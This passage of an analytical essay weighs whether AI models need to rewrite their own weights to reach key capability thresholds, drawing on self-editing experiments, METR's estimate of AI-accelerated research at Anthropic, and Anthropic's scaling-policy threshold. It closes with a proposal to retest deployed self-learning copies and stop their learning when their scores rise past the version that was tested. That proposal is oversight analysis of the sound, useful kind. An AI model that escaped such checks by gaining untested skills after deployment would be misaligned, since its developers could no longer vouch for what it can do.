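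250 × 80,000 = 20 million tokens

so notes that fitted into the context would have to be less than a hundredth as long as the original. For facts, this may not matter much. Most of what an employee reads is not worth remembering, and a model can search old files when it needs a detail. It matters more for skills, such as judging which customers' complaints are serious, because people often can't write down how they do it.

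The experiment with Manchu and Kalamang comes closest to demonstrating such a threshold, because only the network with slowly changing memory coped well with learning one language after the other. However, the models were small, and a much larger one might be able to fit both grammars in its context and use them.

A direct test would give three copies of one model the same six months of work, perhaps in an accounts department with many unwritten conventions. The first could only keep notes and search them. The second could also change its weights as it worked. The third would keep notes and get an ordinary training run on its experience every weekend. All three would have the same total computing power.

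If the copy with notes stopped improving while the other two continued, the job would require lasting changes to the weights. If the copy with weekend training did as well as the one that learned continuously, the job wouldn't require a model that changes while in use, and the developer could test each weekend's version before anyone relied on it. Step 5 holds only if the continuously learning copy succeeds where both of the others fail. So far there is little evidence either way.

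### The jump between 9 and 27 billion weights

Fan and colleagues describe a different threshold, which is how large a model must be before it can adapt itself. Only the largest of their four models improved itself, so they say that the ability to rewrite one's own weights "emerges with scale". Their claim doesn't cover what a model could do after adapting itself. A sharp threshold of this kind would matter for safety, because developers might get no warning from smaller models, but it wouldn't show that step 5 is true.

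In any case, four model sizes are too few to show whether the change is abrupt or gradual. It appears between 9 and 27 billion weights, a threefold increase and the widest gap in the series. Zhang and Li's self-editing study doesn't fill that gap because it used only a 27-billion-weight model.

Fan and colleagues also recorded how far each model got. They list six things a session needs: code that runs, runs of the model itself, tests of its edits, readings of its internal activity, decisions that follow the tests, and an edit that works on new problems. These are the results for models working on their own weights:

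| Model (weights) | Share of its code that worked | Steps reached, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 10% | 0 |
| 4 billion | 88% | 3 |
| 9 billion | 63% | 4 |
| 27 billion, same token limit as the others | 75% | 5 |
| 27 billion, shorter token limit | 88% | 6 |

At the token limit that all the models shared, the count rose from 0 to 3, 4 and 5, which looks much more gradual than "only the largest succeeds" suggests. The largest model reached the sixth step only with shorter answers, which left it time for more tests. When the task was to repair a damaged copy, the counts were 0, 3, 3 and 6. That looks more like a jump, although the share of working code rose fairly steadily, from 1% to 37%, 69% and 92%.

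Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo explained in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) how steady progress can look sudden. Many tests count an answer as right only if every part of it is right. If a model gets each part right with probability p, and an answer has n parts, its chance of passing is

pⁿ

which stays close to zero for a long time and then shoots up. When they gave language models partial credit for sums that were nearly right, the apparent jumps in arithmetic mostly turned into smooth curves. They also produced artificial "jumps" in image networks by choosing a harsher measure.

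The same arithmetic applies to self-editing. Imagine four models that get each of the six steps right 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the time, and treat the steps as independent. Their chances of completing all six are

0.3⁶ ≈ 0.1%, 0.5⁶ ≈ 1.6%, 0.7⁶ ≈ 12%, 0.9⁶ ≈ 53%

With one session each, the three weaker models would all fail about 87% of the time, and the strongest would succeed about half the time. A researcher could easily get the pattern that Fan and colleagues found, even if each model improved on the last by the same amount. The percentages are invented, so this shows only that the pattern doesn't require a sudden change.

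This objection is weaker when pass or fail is what people care about. An edit that completes five of six steps and then ruins the model is useless, so smooth improvement on the separate steps doesn't make the practical change less abrupt. But researchers who measure those steps can see the change coming.

To show a real jump, researchers would need to test models of several sizes between 9 and 27 billion parameters, with dozens of sessions at each size and a graded measure such as the average effect of every edit a model proposes. They could then fit a smooth curve and one with a break to the results from some of the sizes, and see which better predicts the rest. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used this method on AI progress over time. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which write out their working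 before they answer.

Researchers should also choose where to put the break before they see the data. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives an example from Anthropic's figures, which put models on a single scale of general ability. With a break at Opus 4.5, progress speeds up from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With a break one model later, at Opus 4.6, it speeds up from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28.

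### Faster research with models that don't rewrite themselves

Fan and colleagues make a stronger claim for self-adaptation, calling self-rewriting "a necessary step toward recursive self-improvement", a process in which AI keeps improving the AI that does the improving. Their paper begins with Alan Turing's 1947 remark that a machine could learn from experience if it could alter its own instructions. They want models to learn while they work, as people do. Their method also needs little computing power, since each session behind the largest gains took a few hours on a single graphics processor.

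It is doubtful that the step is necessary. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks from August to October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It reviewed internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. On the simplest reading, the pace without that help would have been

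1 + 0.2 × (2 − 1) = 1.2 times the old one

The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. It also relies heavily on tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Because of the redactions, outsiders can't check the most important part of the case.

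If the estimate is roughly right, the effect on individual researchers must be much larger than a doubling. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out. (Cotra is at METR but did not take part in the study.) A model's ability depends on the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, so their growth rates add up:

growth in ability = growth in computing power + growth in efficiency

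Suppose growth in computing power and gains in efficiency each used to contribute 1 unit of progress a year, for a total of 2. For the total to reach 4 without faster growth in computing power, efficiency gains have to contribute 3, three times as much as before. These gains depend on researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, efficiency gains grow with the square root of labour, so tripling the gains takes nine times as much labour.

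Cotra's range is about four to nine times, rising to perhaps ten after allowing for each improvement being harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times. Cotra calls the calculation very uncertain, and its result would be much smaller if the true acceleration were 1.4.

AI models can help improve AI without changing while in use. They can help people write code and run experiments, and the results go into training the next model. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "recursive AI", for a system that could carry out the whole research cycle without people and produce markedly better systems. They say it could arrive before AGI, and so presumably before a system with the lasting memory that their definition of AGI requires.

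However, METR's findings don't show that frozen models could do everything. People still take part in the research at Anthropic, and a model that retains nothing from last month's failed experiments might be a poor replacement for a person who remembers them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR observed no bottleneck to further acceleration, but also notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Continual learning could be one of them, in which case research could become much faster without it, but not fully automated.

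### Anthropic's threshold

The third kind of threshold is one that people write down. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out when the company must take extra precautions. In the version of July 2026, as Cotra describes it, the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" has two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
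2. The plausible cause is AI automating the research, and not faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

In early November 2026, Anthropic said in its public share offering documents that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra read METR's report as showing that the company had already crossed it. In an amended filing of 10 November, Anthropic then said that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

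The words "or expects" make this possible by letting the company act before the acceleration arrives. That is sensible for a precaution, but it also makes the announcement partly a forecast. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows how hard it can be to tell when a threshold has been crossed. It agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold by then.

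A threshold has to be set somewhere, and a factor of two is easy to remember because it is a round number, but the technology need not change in any special way at that point. Mowshowitz estimates a factor of about 1.9 with recent internal models included, up from about 1.7 before, and a company at 1.9 is in almost the same position as one at 2.1.

To find out whether a company has crossed such a line, evaluators need to measure how fast it is progressing, including its unreleased models, and how fast it would have progressed without AI's help. The second is much harder to measure. Anthropic could randomly assign some research projects to teams that may use only last year's models, then compare how far each team gets. This would slow the company's progress somewhat, but it would provide better evidence than staff surveys.

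Neither of Anthropic's conditions mentions continual learning or changes to a model's own weights. A self-adapting model would count towards them only if it sped up research, and a company can meet both with models whose weights stay fixed. The announcement is therefore no evidence for step 5. It is unconfirmed whether any other developer's policy mentions continual learning.

Even if step 5 is false, there is a reason to name self-adaptation as a capability threshold, because a copy that kept learning from its users might acquire a dangerous skill after passing the developer's tests, without speeding up anyone's research. A policy could require the developer to repeat the tests on a sample of the copies in use, and to stop a copy from learning if its scores exceeded those of the version that passed by more than a set amount.
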